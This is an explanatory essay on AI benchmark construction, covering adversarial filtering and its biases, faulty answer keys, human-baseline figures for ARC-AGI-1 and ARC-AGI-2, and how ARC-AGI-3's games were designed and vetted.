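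The third round looks slightly easier for the writers than the second, but it added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds, the model's confirmed error rate kept falling, to 6.9%. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first round's test questions, 48.9% on the second's and 44.4% on the third's. Guessing would score 33%. Individual checkers agreed with the writer's label about 85% of the time, so these questions are less clearly easy for people than HellaSwag's.

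*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where anyone could try to fool current models at four language tasks. The paper reported confirmed error rates of 33.2% for inference, 33.7% for answering questions about a passage, 35.0% for judging sentiment and 43.9% for detecting hate speech. The inference rate is hard to reconcile with the confirmed rate of 9.5% over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, because Adversarial NLI supplied nearly all of the inference examples. The two papers presumably count attempts differently, so the higher rate doesn't mean that models had got worse.

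### Hard for the model that did the filtering

One model may correctly answer questions that another fails. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues examined how much this matters. They ran AFLite on four existing tests with each of 18 models as the filter, then gave every filtered test to all 18 models.

Filtering with a strong model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the model used as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose. The ranking also changed from one filter to the next. All the filtered scores were between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could reorder the models.

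Adversarial NLI shows the same effect. In the first round, the model that writers had to fool scored zero on the resulting test, because the test contains only examples it got wrong. In the second round, the RoBERTa models that writers had to fool scored 19.3%, well below chance, while BERT, which is weaker on ordinary tests, scored 32.6%.

HellaSwag is a partial exception. BERT was its filter but still had the highest score at release, probably because the weaker models made most of the same mistakes as BERT, plus others. Filtering is less effective against models stronger than the filter. When Zellers and colleagues filtered with a small BERT, a BERT three times the size scored 63% on the result. A low score on a filtered benchmark should therefore be reported with the name of the filtering model, and Phang and colleagues advise against using that model's own score to measure difficulty.

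### Bad luck on the first run

Even the filtering model would do better on a second attempt. Suppose it answers 900 easy questions with a 95% chance of success on each, and 100 hard ones with a 20% chance. It will fail about 45 easy questions and 80 hard ones. A designer who keeps only those 125 has a benchmark on which the model scored zero. If the same model, unchanged, takes it again, it should get about 43 of the easy questions and 16 of the hard ones right, for a score of 47%.

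Choosing questions that a model failed selects partly for hard questions and partly for ones the model missed by chance. Scores on these questions therefore tend to rise on a retest, an effect called regression to the mean.

Chance also affects training, even for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. *Beat the AI* (2020), which had people write reading comprehension questions against a live model, tested this. The live model necessarily scored 0.0 on the questions it had got wrong. Copies trained on the same data, with only the random starting values and the order of the examples changed, did better. The paper therefore recommends using several models at once, as Nie and colleagues had done in their second and third rounds.

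Repeating the test also helps. If the designer in the example kept only questions that the model had failed three times in a row, about 51 hard questions and almost no easy ones would remain, and the model would score about 20% on a fourth run. Similarly, a designer who keeps only questions that a few testers solved must measure the human solve rate with new testers, or the rate will be too high.

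### Wrong answer keys pile up

Adversarial filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have this fault, and the model is marked wrong on all 50. If the model gets 90% of the other 950 right, it misses 95. The filter keeps those 95 and the 50 faulty questions, so 34% of the new benchmark is faulty. If a better model gets 98% of the 950 right, it misses only 19, and the faulty share rises to 72%.

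In general, if a share *e* of the candidates is faulty and the model answers a share *p* of the sound ones correctly, the faulty share after filtering is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)).

As *p* approaches 1, the faulty share approaches 100%, however small *e* is. The assumption is a little pessimistic, because a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key. On questions with two options, the 90% model would match about five of every 50 wrong keys, which lowers the faulty share from 34% to 32%.

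The experiments support this. In Adversarial NLI, the share of apparent model errors that checkers did not confirm rose from 38% to 51% when a stronger model replaced BERT. Not all of these were mistakes in the answer key, since checkers also rejected debatable statements, and writers may have grown careless by their eighth or ninth try. In two of their tests, Phang and colleagues had labels from five people for every question, and found that stronger filters kept questions on which those people had agreed less. They could not tell whether the questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

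The effect can also help find errors in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two questions with wrong keys in a 28-question high-school exam.

### What human checks fix, and what they cost

Benchmark builders can remove most faulty questions by having people answer each surviving question without seeing the key, then dropping any question where their answer differs from the key. Suppose a checker gives the true answer 95% of the time and, on faulty questions, otherwise gives the same wrong answer as the key. In the example with the 98% model, one such check leaves about 18 sound questions and 2.5 faulty ones, so the faulty share drops from 72% to 12%. A second checker brings it below 1%.

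That calculation is valid only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. If the wording misleads everyone in the same way, they will all confirm the wrong answer. In one Adversarial NLI story, a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The writer's statement that he gave *some* of it was labelled "definitely incorrect", and both checkers agreed. The model had chosen "definitely correct", which is logically defensible, since anyone who gives all of something has given some of it. Such cases seem uncommon. An expert who reviewed 500 questions from each round found that only 3–4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

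Human checking is affordable when the questions are easy for people. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid workers 40 cents to write a pair of sentences and three cents each time they checked one. WinoGrande cost about $22,000 in wages, or $1.80 for each question that survived the filter, although the rejected questions were useful for training. Kiela and colleagues reported that a confirmed example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier inference sets collected without a model. They expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool, which also affects whether enough new tasks can be found.

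Checking the questions corrects only errors in the answer key. It does not remove questions that are hard for one particular model or that the model failed by bad luck, because those questions are sound and people answer them correctly.

### Bowman and Dahl's criticism

In April 2021, the same month as *Dynabench*, Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* argued against the whole approach. They agreed that the old benchmarks were worn out, but wrote that a set of questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

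They also argue that if the filtering model handles negation well, the filter removes the questions about negation, and the benchmark no longer covers a skill it is supposed to measure. A later model could then get worse at negation without anyone noticing.

They also thought that filtering rewards models for being different from the model used to filter, rather than for being better. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, and their errors are unrelated. On a benchmark made from the first model's 100 failures, the first model scores zero. The second is equally good but scores about 90%, because it misses only about ten of those questions and most of its other errors were on questions that were filtered out.

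Bowman and Dahl preferred ordinary test sets with better questions, more careful labelling and many more items. Distinguishing a model that scores 98.0% from one that scores 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as distinguishing 80% from 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even with very fast workers. A filtered test needs far fewer questions because it leaves out many that every model can answer.

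Kiela and colleagues answered similar objections, though not in reply to that paper. They conceded that writing questions to fool a model produces unnatural text, and suggested mixing in ordinary questions. They proposed scoring each new model on all earlier rounds as well, to stop models from forgetting old skills. They also proposed using several different models as the opponent, so that the choice of questions wouldn't depend on one model's quirks. They admitted that they had no real answer for models that don't exist yet, but hoped that a group of good current models would be a fair substitute. In favor of the method, they argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if people are going to rely on these systems for anything critical.

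That reply deals with coverage better than with the incentive to be different. A group of opposing models is less quirky than a single one, but questions that a new model gets wrong still enter the test only if the whole group gets them wrong too. Phang, Bowman and colleagues confirmed much of the criticism in a paper that November, but they still thought the method could work if designers took more care. Filtering seems a defensible way to find what current models get wrong, but it is a poor way to rank them.

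### An audited case: Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is the best-known recent benchmark that selects questions by model failure. Its organisers accepted each of its 2,500 expert-level questions only after leading models had failed it. The questions are hard for people too, so it is not a human-easy benchmark, but it is similarly prone to wrong answer keys, and several groups have audited it.

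FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) covers the whole exam. Only 668 questions passed its first stage as correct in every part, though many of the others failed because of the written explanation, not the answer. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Models had apparently been solving many of these questions but were marked wrong.

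None of these audits covered the submissions that the models had answered correctly, so they don't show how many of the errors came from the filter and how many from the ordinary difficulty of writing questions at this level. Almost anyone can check a WinoGrande sentence for errors for three cents, but checking a doctoral physics question takes a physicist and possibly an afternoon. When a benchmark uses tasks that are easy for people, the testers who show that people can solve them also check the answer key.

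## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, 2019 to 2026

People write ARC-AGI puzzles by hand, as they did Winograd schemas, but each puzzle has its own rule. François Chollet intended this to keep AI systems from succeeding through training or shortcuts, because practice on old puzzles would not reveal the rule of a new one. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI for about five years, and ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, for about one.

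### Intelligence as efficient learning

Like the green-clump puzzle, every ARC-AGI task consists of a few demonstration pairs, usually three, and one or more test pairs, in which the solver has to draw the "after" grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two tries at each test grid. When it announced the second version, ARC Prize (2025) explained that it allows the extra try because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and others may be ambiguous by accident.

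The puzzles follow from a definition of intelligence. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a general intelligence as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. A Go program doesn't meet this definition even if it beats every human player, because it can only play Go and its developers could give it as many practice games as it needed. In the formal version in Chollet's 2019 paper, a system is more intelligent if it becomes skilled at tasks unlike those it has seen, and less intelligent the more built-in knowledge and practice it needs to do so.

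ARC-AGI tries to hold knowledge and practice constant. The puzzles require only core knowledge, which children have by about age four, according to the psychological research that Chollet and colleagues cite. For practice, solvers get about three demonstration pairs per puzzle. If two solvers start with the same knowledge and see the same examples, the one who solves more puzzles is presumably better at working out rules.

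This works well enough for people who have never seen the test, but it is less secure for a program, because its developers decide what it practises on. The designers published 400 training puzzles to teach the format and the core knowledge, and another 400 for developers to test their systems on. They kept 100 more private for contests. In mid-2024 they added a semi-private set of 100 for commercial models. ARC Prize can test these models only by sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, so there is some risk that the puzzles will leak.

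### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and a lot of brute force

For years, the evidence that people could solve the private puzzles came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved all 100. *ARC-AGI-2*, the technical report on the second version, attributes scores like these to people at the higher end of the intelligence range, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary person would score.

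H-ARC, a later crowd study by LeGris and colleagues, found that people averaged 76% on the easier half of the public puzzles and 64% on the harder half, but it gave no average for the private set. AI systems generally scored lower on the private set than on the public ones, and it may have been harder for people too. Contest entrants were therefore tested on hidden puzzles for which nobody had a reliable average human score.

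The private puzzles also turned out to be easier for machines than Chollet had intended. In the first contest, held on the data science website Kaggle in 2020, most successful entries used brute-force program search. This kind of program has a list of simple operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring. It tries every combination until one turns all the "before" grids in the demonstrations into the right "after" grids, then applies that combination to the test grid. The program doesn't need to understand the puzzle. With 50 operations, there are 125,000 ways to chain three of them, and a computer can check them all quickly.

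The winning entry scored 20%, but the designers later found that all the entries together had solved 49% of the private puzzles. They concluded that nearly half of the test could be solved with computing power instead of reasoning.

The remaining puzzles were much harder for AI. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. That year's contest raised it to 55.5%. The leading teams used test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle while solving it. Some entries briefly retrained a neural network on the puzzle's demonstration pairs before answering. Test-time adaptation is closer than trying every combination to what Chollet meant by intelligence, because the system learns from a handful of examples.

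Some of the improvement may have come from entrants fitting their programs to the test puzzles. All four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them in total. A single score reveals very little about the puzzles, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its program to those 100 puzzles.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 came close to saturating ARC-AGI-1, with scores of 76% and 88% on the semi-private set, but at a price few people would pay. The cost may have been far higher than ARC Prize first announced. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* estimates $200 a task for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher one, instead of $26 and $4,560. At $20,000 a task, the higher score would have cost about $2 million for 100 puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following spring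 scored 53% at its medium setting.

That qualification does not apply to later models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to November 2026, lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The identical scores suggest that all of these models fail the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles have a faulty or ambiguous answer.

### Testing people on ARC-AGI-2

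For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize ran its own study of people. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to a conference room in San Diego, at most 34 at a time. After a short survey and a tutorial, each person worked alone at a computer on randomly assigned tasks. There were 515 sessions of 90 minutes each, and some people attended more than one. Participants received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved.

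The study covered 1,417 candidate tasks, according to the summary of *ARC-AGI-2* on ARC Prize's website. About a third of the tasks had more than one test pair, for a total of 1,848 pairs. People made 13,405 attempts at these pairs, and 8,277 attempts (62%) succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. A survey asked participants about occupation, programming, mathematics and experience with puzzles, and none of these was clearly related to how well they did.

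A task qualified if at least two people solved it within two tries, so the benchmark could include some puzzles that few people can solve. At this first stage, solving one test pair was enough, even if the task had several. Two independent testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets. More than 300 candidate tasks were rejected because fewer than two people solved them, and ARC Prize has kept them as possible material for an even harder benchmark.

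Reviewers then compared the qualifying tasks, looking for pairs that a single program could solve, and removed the overlap. They divided the harder tasks into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 each. Average human solve rates on the three sets differed by at most one percentage point. Tasks that most people had solved easily went into a public training set of 1,000, along with puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

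The pay scheme may have led the study to underestimate people's ability. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who earns $5 per solution in a fixed 90 minutes should leave a hard puzzle for an easier one. People in the study solved an average of 16 test pairs per session, or one every five and a half minutes. Someone who spent another 11 minutes on a hard puzzle would therefore have given up about two others, worth up to $10, for a chance at $5. The same people would probably have solved a larger share if they had been given a set number of puzzles and no time limit.

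### Why there are five human scores

Articles about ARC-AGI-2 give the human score as 60%, 62%, 66%, 75% or 100%. All five figures come from ARC Prize, but they measure different things.

| Score | What it measures | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Average human score in the launch table | Semi-private set |
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded | All 1,848 candidate pairs, including later rejects |
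| 66% | Share of attempted tasks that the average tester solved | Whatever that tester attempted |
| 75% | Share of people who solved the average test pair | Pairs that passed selection |
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved | All tasks in the three evaluation sets |

The 62% includes attempts on puzzles that ARC Prize later rejected because hardly anyone could solve them. The figure for the final pairs is higher, at 75%, mainly because it excludes those puzzles. According to the LessWrong post, the easier training set probably accounts for much of the 75% too. The 75% also seems to come from the same attempts that ARC Prize used to choose the tasks, so some puzzles are in the final set partly because their testers happened to do well.

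The 66% is the average of each person's success rate, not the share of all attempts that succeeded. Suppose one tester solves 32 of 40 puzzles and another solves 4 of 10. Together they solved 36 of 50, or 72%, but the average of their individual rates, 80% and 40%, is 60%. The 66% also counts whole tasks, whereas the 62% counts each test pair separately.

The 60% figure is the best of these to compare with an AI score, because ARC Prize also tests commercial models on the semi-private set. The LessWrong post gives a lower figure. Its writer read from a chart in the technical report that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, then divided by the nine or ten people who, according to ARC Prize, tried each one, which gives at most 53%. However, 13,405 attempts on 1,848 pairs is only about seven per pair. If seven people tried each semi-private task, the rate would be nearly 70%,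 and with eight it would be 60%. ARC Prize's figure is therefore plausible, though it could be several points too high or too low.

The 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 means that ARC Prize found at least two people who could solve each task, but they could be a different two each time, and no one person scored 100%. If ten people each solved two of ten tasks, and each task had exactly two solvers, the panel would score 100% and each member would score 20%. The launch table gives 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which, according to the LessWrong post, is the score of a single tester. A reader who compares the two figures could easily conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people.

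Journalists reported different human scores from the same table. The Decoder wrote that a "human expert panel" had solved every task, although the testers were members of the public. In *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, Johnivan (2025) gave the human panel's score as 60%.

Pooling raises machines' scores too. In 2020, the best single entry on ARC-AGI-1 solved 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%. It is reasonable to compare a panel of people with a pool of AI systems, or an average person with one system, but comparing a panel with one system exaggerates the gap.

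The launch table also gives an average human score of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1. This matches the H-ARC average for the harder public puzzles after three tries, although the table's other scores allow two. After two tries, the H-ARC average was 60.2%, almost the same as the 60% for ARC-AGI-2. But the ARC-AGI-2 testers worked under supervision and earned much more for a correct answer, so their puzzles were probably harder, even though the similar scores appear to support ARC Prize's statement that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans". *ARC-AGI-2* acknowledges that people could solve many of the first version's puzzles almost at once, whereas every puzzle in the second takes some deliberate thought.

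### What made ARC-AGI-2 harder for AI

To make ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize first removed from the evaluation sets every old puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved. This was a form of adversarial filtering against the 2020 search programs. The winning program from 2020 scored 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2. As with other filtered benchmarks, this drop is better evidence of the filter's effect than of how later systems would do.

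The designers had also studied where AI reasoning models went wrong, and wrote new puzzles around those weaknesses. The grids are generally larger and contain more objects. *ARC-AGI-2* describes four ways in which the rules became more complicated:

- **Several rules at once.** In one puzzle, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside it, and fit each into the hole of the same shape.
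- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.
- **Rules that change with context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outlines determines which side.
- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle.** Small coloured rectangles with one, two or more holes serve as a key. A larger shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

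Models in early 2025 found puzzles in which shapes stood for something especially difficult. They checked for symmetry, tried reflections and even identified which parts of the grid were connected, but did not treat shapes such as rectangles as symbols. If a puzzle had only one or two rules that applied everywhere, the same models could usually find them.

Longer rules are also a good defence against blind search. The 50 operations from the earlier example can form nearly 100 quadrillion different chains of ten. More selective search can still solve some tasks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program that has no neural network and uses pattern detectors to decide which combinations to try. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of processor time and a tiny fraction of a cent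 per task. No AI system had come close to that score when the benchmark was new.

### From 3% to 95.8%

In May 2025 the released version of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2024 contest winner scored 2.5%. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as noise, so the benchmark was still too hard to show which of these systems was better. ARC-AGI-1 had become too easy to separate the best systems.

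| Date | System | Score | Test set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | Semi-private | |
| December 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | Semi-private | $31 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Semi-private | |
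| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Semi-private | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Semi-private | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private | |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | Private | |

Contest entries are lower in the table partly because they had far fewer resources. In 2025, each entry had to solve 240 puzzles without internet access in 12 hours on four graphics cards, which is about $50 of computing time. Commercial models faced no such limits, although ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* only includes systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

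Poetiq, an AI company, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model. Chollet and colleagues call its method a refinement loop: the system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses what went wrong to propose a better one. ARC-AGI puzzles suit this approach because the demonstration pairs include their answers, so the system can check whether a proposed rule reproduces all three "after" grids and try again if it doesn't. Poetiq's loop cost $31 a task, compared with $0.81 for the model alone and the $17 ARC Prize had spent on its human testers. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% for $1.90 a task.

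In its analysis of its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that AI can reliably learn a task if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and the answers can be checked. People seem to need less knowledge of the subject. By then ARC-AGI puzzles met both conditions, since the public ones had been online for years and every puzzle includes a way to check an answer.

When AI overtook people depends on which human score is used. At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 roughly matched the LessWrong post's estimate of 53% for people. Google's Gemini Deep Think then reached 85%, well above ARC Prize's human average of 60% and above the human score of 75% for the final test pairs. No model or known person has matched the panel's 100%.

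The LessWrong post predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%, and its writer had not expected even 85% to be possible. One reason was that some puzzles might be ambiguous. If a puzzle has several equally good answers, even a perfect solver can only guess which one the designers chose, and this might explain why so few people solved some of the puzzles. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is strong evidence that few puzzles are ambiguous in this way. If a quarter of them had four equally good answers each, a perfect solver with two tries would average only 87.5%. Most of the puzzles that people failed to solve were apparently hard but had one best answer. Alternatively, models may have become familiar enough with ARC-AGI puzzles to guess which answer the designers preferred.

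Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for AI's success on this kind of puzzle. Frontier models take the semi-private test on their makers' servers, so some of its 120 puzzles could have leaked, but the private puzzles used in the contest have never left ARC Prize's control. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles in the December 2026 results, and that Chen's scored highest, at 91.25%. The best entry a year earlier had scored 24%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

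ARC-AGI-2 can still separate weaker models. Systems newly listed in October and November 2026 scored from 1.9% to 95.8%. But at the top, the three leading companies' newest models were within a few points of one another, a difference of only a handful of puzzles in a set of 120.

### Had the models learned the format?

Even if no hidden puzzle leaked, models may have been trained on very similar ones. The best evidence is still that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's code for matching numbers to colours, though its prompt did not include that code. The model must have recognised the format from the layout of the numbers alone.

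The model's knowledge that 3 means green is evidence of how much ARC-AGI material it had seen, though it does not help solve a puzzle, since the rules are the same in any colours. Chollet and colleagues think that this material raised scores on both versions of the test. They describe this as a new kind of overfitting. An overfitted model has normally memorised its training examples and fails on anything else. Reasoning models can adapt what they know to somewhat different problems, which Chollet and colleagues count as real progress. But if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that has trained heavily on the public ones will do better on the hidden ones than its general ability would suggest.

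ARC Prize deliberately matched the public, semi-private and private puzzles in difficulty so that a score on one set would predict a score on another. This similarity makes the public set useful for measurement, but it also makes it good training material.

Developers can also use software to generate new puzzles in the same style. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, made "heavy use of synthetic data generation" to improve its model, according to Chollet and colleagues. A system trained on many thousands of these puzzles still has to work out the rule of each hidden puzzle, but its training will have included most of the ingredients, such as holes that act as a key or shapes that stack to one side. Under Chollet's definition, this extra training should count against the system. The benchmark's percentage score doesn't adjust for it, so the score measures skill at ARC-AGI puzzles better than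 it measures how efficiently a system acquired that skill.

Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much the practice helped or tell whether any company had trained on ARC-AGI material deliberately. Small systems from the 2025 contest show roughly what is possible without much outside knowledge. CompressARC starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. It solved at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in its test but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and no general training on text, reached 45% and 8%. By 2026, according to Faisal, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These programs contain no information about the world outside the puzzles, so a fairly high score does not require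 broad intelligence.

They differ from the frontier models in too many other ways to show how much of the 95.8% came from familiarity. Measuring that would require training the same large model twice, once with ARC-style puzzles and once without. The designers decided not to wait for such a test, and by the end of 2025 they had concluded that new puzzles in the old format would not be enough. They were building ARC-AGI-3 as a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

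## How ARC-AGI-3 made and admitted its games, 2025 to 2026

An ARC-AGI-3 game opens with a coloured picture and almost no words. On the start screen of one early game, ARC Prize told players only that they would have to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. In the game ls20, the picture is a map and only the four arrow keys work. Each press moves an object on the map and uses one of a limited number of moves, and a bar on the screen shows how many are left. Nothing else changes until the next press, so quick reactions don't help.

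*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes what the player has to work out. The player has a symbol, which the paper calls a key, and the level's exit opens only when the key has the right shape. Another object on the map changes that shape. If the player runs out of moves, the level restarts. The second level adds objects that restore moves, and on the third the key's colour matters too. By the eighth and last level of the 2025 version, the player can see only part of the map.

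The other games have the same format. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A game can use up to five keys, clicks on any cell, and an undo button, and the player can see which of these are available. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add new rules and combine them with earlier ones. Players know they have succeeded only because the next level begins. The games' names are four-character codes, because the designers worried that a real name would hint at the goal.

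ARC-AGI-2 puzzles give the solver all the evidence at once and show what kind of answer is needed. In a game, the player also has to decide what to try, work out what counts as winning, and plan a series of moves. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, paid people to talk while they played, and collected 144 complete runs by 64 players. In the game bp35, gravity can pull the player upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea after trying to use it and failing. In the game lf52, another player clicked repeatedly without understanding how to move objects along some tracks, then discovered that the arrow keys moved several platforms together.

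Of the actions that people took to learn something, 49% tested a particular idea and 41% explored something unfamiliar without any idea of what would happen. A complete run took about 950 actions on average.

### From a half-page idea to a finished game

ARC Prize released three games as a preview in July 2025. Over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games online in the first month, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Most of them beat the games, but ARC Prize couldn't use their results as a human baseline because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in. ARC Prize planned a controlled study of more than 200 people for the full benchmark.

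It also needed over a hundred more games. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said it set up a game studio to make them. A lead designer and an engineer started with Unity, a standard commercial game engine, but found it too slow for such simple graphics, so the team wrote its own engine in Python. The foundation eventually hired eleven developers, switched them to variable pay partway through, and fired those who didn't work out.

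Each game went through four stages:

1. **Specification.** A developer describes the idea in about half a page, and the rest of the team criticises it.
2. **Prototype.** The developer builds the game and colleagues play it.
3. **Outside testing.** Members of the public play it without having seen it before.
4. **Acceptance.** If enough of them finish it, the game is ready for the benchmark.

When too few testers finished a game, it went back to the developer for rework. The studio looked at how many people had completed each level and watched replays to see where they got stuck. Because games moved through the stages at different speeds, developers worked fastest with three or four under way at once.

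*ARC-AGI-3* reports that coming up with ideas was often the most challenging part of making the games, and the designers' requirements may explain why. A game could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". It needed several rules that worked together, because the designers did not want games that just scaled up a single rule. It also had to differ from existing video games and from every earlier game in the set.

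During the preview, the foundation said on its *ARC-AGI-3* web page that finding innovative ideas was a primary challenge, and it invited the public to send some in. It asked for games that people could learn in under a minute and play in five to ten minutes. The final design rules are somewhat looser and allow about 20 minutes, although the designers say that people can finish most games in a few minutes.

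The foundation tested 414 candidate games on the public and kept 135, or about one in three. It published 25 as a demonstration, put 55 in a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and reserved another 55 for contests. Some of the 279 rejected candidates may be earlier versions of games that the studio reworked and retested, in which case more than a third of the ideas survived.

### Checks for copies and lucky wins

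The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The test catches little more than duplicates. Suppose the shortest possible program for each game is 200 lines long, so the two together take 400. The test would reject the pair only if a joint program took 200 lines or fewer. But a program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it cannot be shorter than 200 lines. The test therefore rejects the pair only if the second game needs no extra code. If the two solutions shared 180 of their 200 lines, the joint program would need 220 lines, and the games would pass. If one game needs a longer program than the other, the test can never reject them.

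In practice, nobody writes the shortest possible program, so the test may also catch some looser copies. The test takes more work as the set grows, and comparing every pair among 135 games would require 9,045 comparisons.

The test does not check whether games resemble ones outside the benchmark, and players did notice resemblances. In a quarter of the complete runs that Liu and colleagues collected, the player compared part of the game to something familiar from elsewhere. AI agents did this about as often. One likened lf52 to peg solitaire, and another used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, to interpret ft09. Such comparisons can mislead, as the Mario pipe did, but a player who knows a similar puzzle has an advantage that core knowledge alone would not give.

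Other checks made sure nobody could win by luck, which the preview had shown was a real problem. When Rudakov and colleagues limited every method to 4,000 moves per game, a program pressing buttons at random completed six levels across the three private preview games. The best contest entry built on a language model had completed five. A more systematic search program recorded every screen it reached and headed for the nearest action it hadn't tried. Without any learning, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in all six preview games in eight hours.

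For the full benchmark, the studio ran random players for up to a million moves and required that they never beat any level after the tutorial. It also mapped levels as networks, in which each point is a game state and each link is a move between states. From such a map, the designers could calculate or at least bound a random player's chance of winning, which they limited to 1 in 10,000.

A random player's chance of winning the first level of ls20 is exactly 1 in 355, well over this limit. The designers accept occasional lucky wins on first levels because these are tutorials. The limit is not hard to meet on later levels. If a level requires seven particular arrow presses in a row and allows no second chance, a random player wins once in 4⁷ = 16,384 tries.

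The only automated player these acceptance rules use to test games is one that moves at random. Unlike adversarial filtering, the rules don't select games because a particular model fails them, so the scores of under 1% that leading models got at launch are more informative. Some selection may still have happened later, because the designers intended the private games to be harder than the public ones for both people and AI.

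### The human study

The foundation ran its tests three days a week at a centre in San Francisco. Participants were members of the public with a range of ages, incomes and occupations, and did not know that the games were for an AI benchmark. In each 90-minute session, they played a series of games without specific instructions. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game, and the game ended at 30 minutes. Participants could restart the current level but could attempt each game only once. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Their action counts also provided the baseline for RHAE, a score that compares how many actions an AI and a human take.

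A game qualified if at least two of ten people finished every level the first time they saw it. ARC Prize had also required two solvers for each ARC-AGI-2 task, but each of those takes a few minutes and has one or two answers to draw, while an ARC-AGI-3 player has to finish at least six levels in a row.

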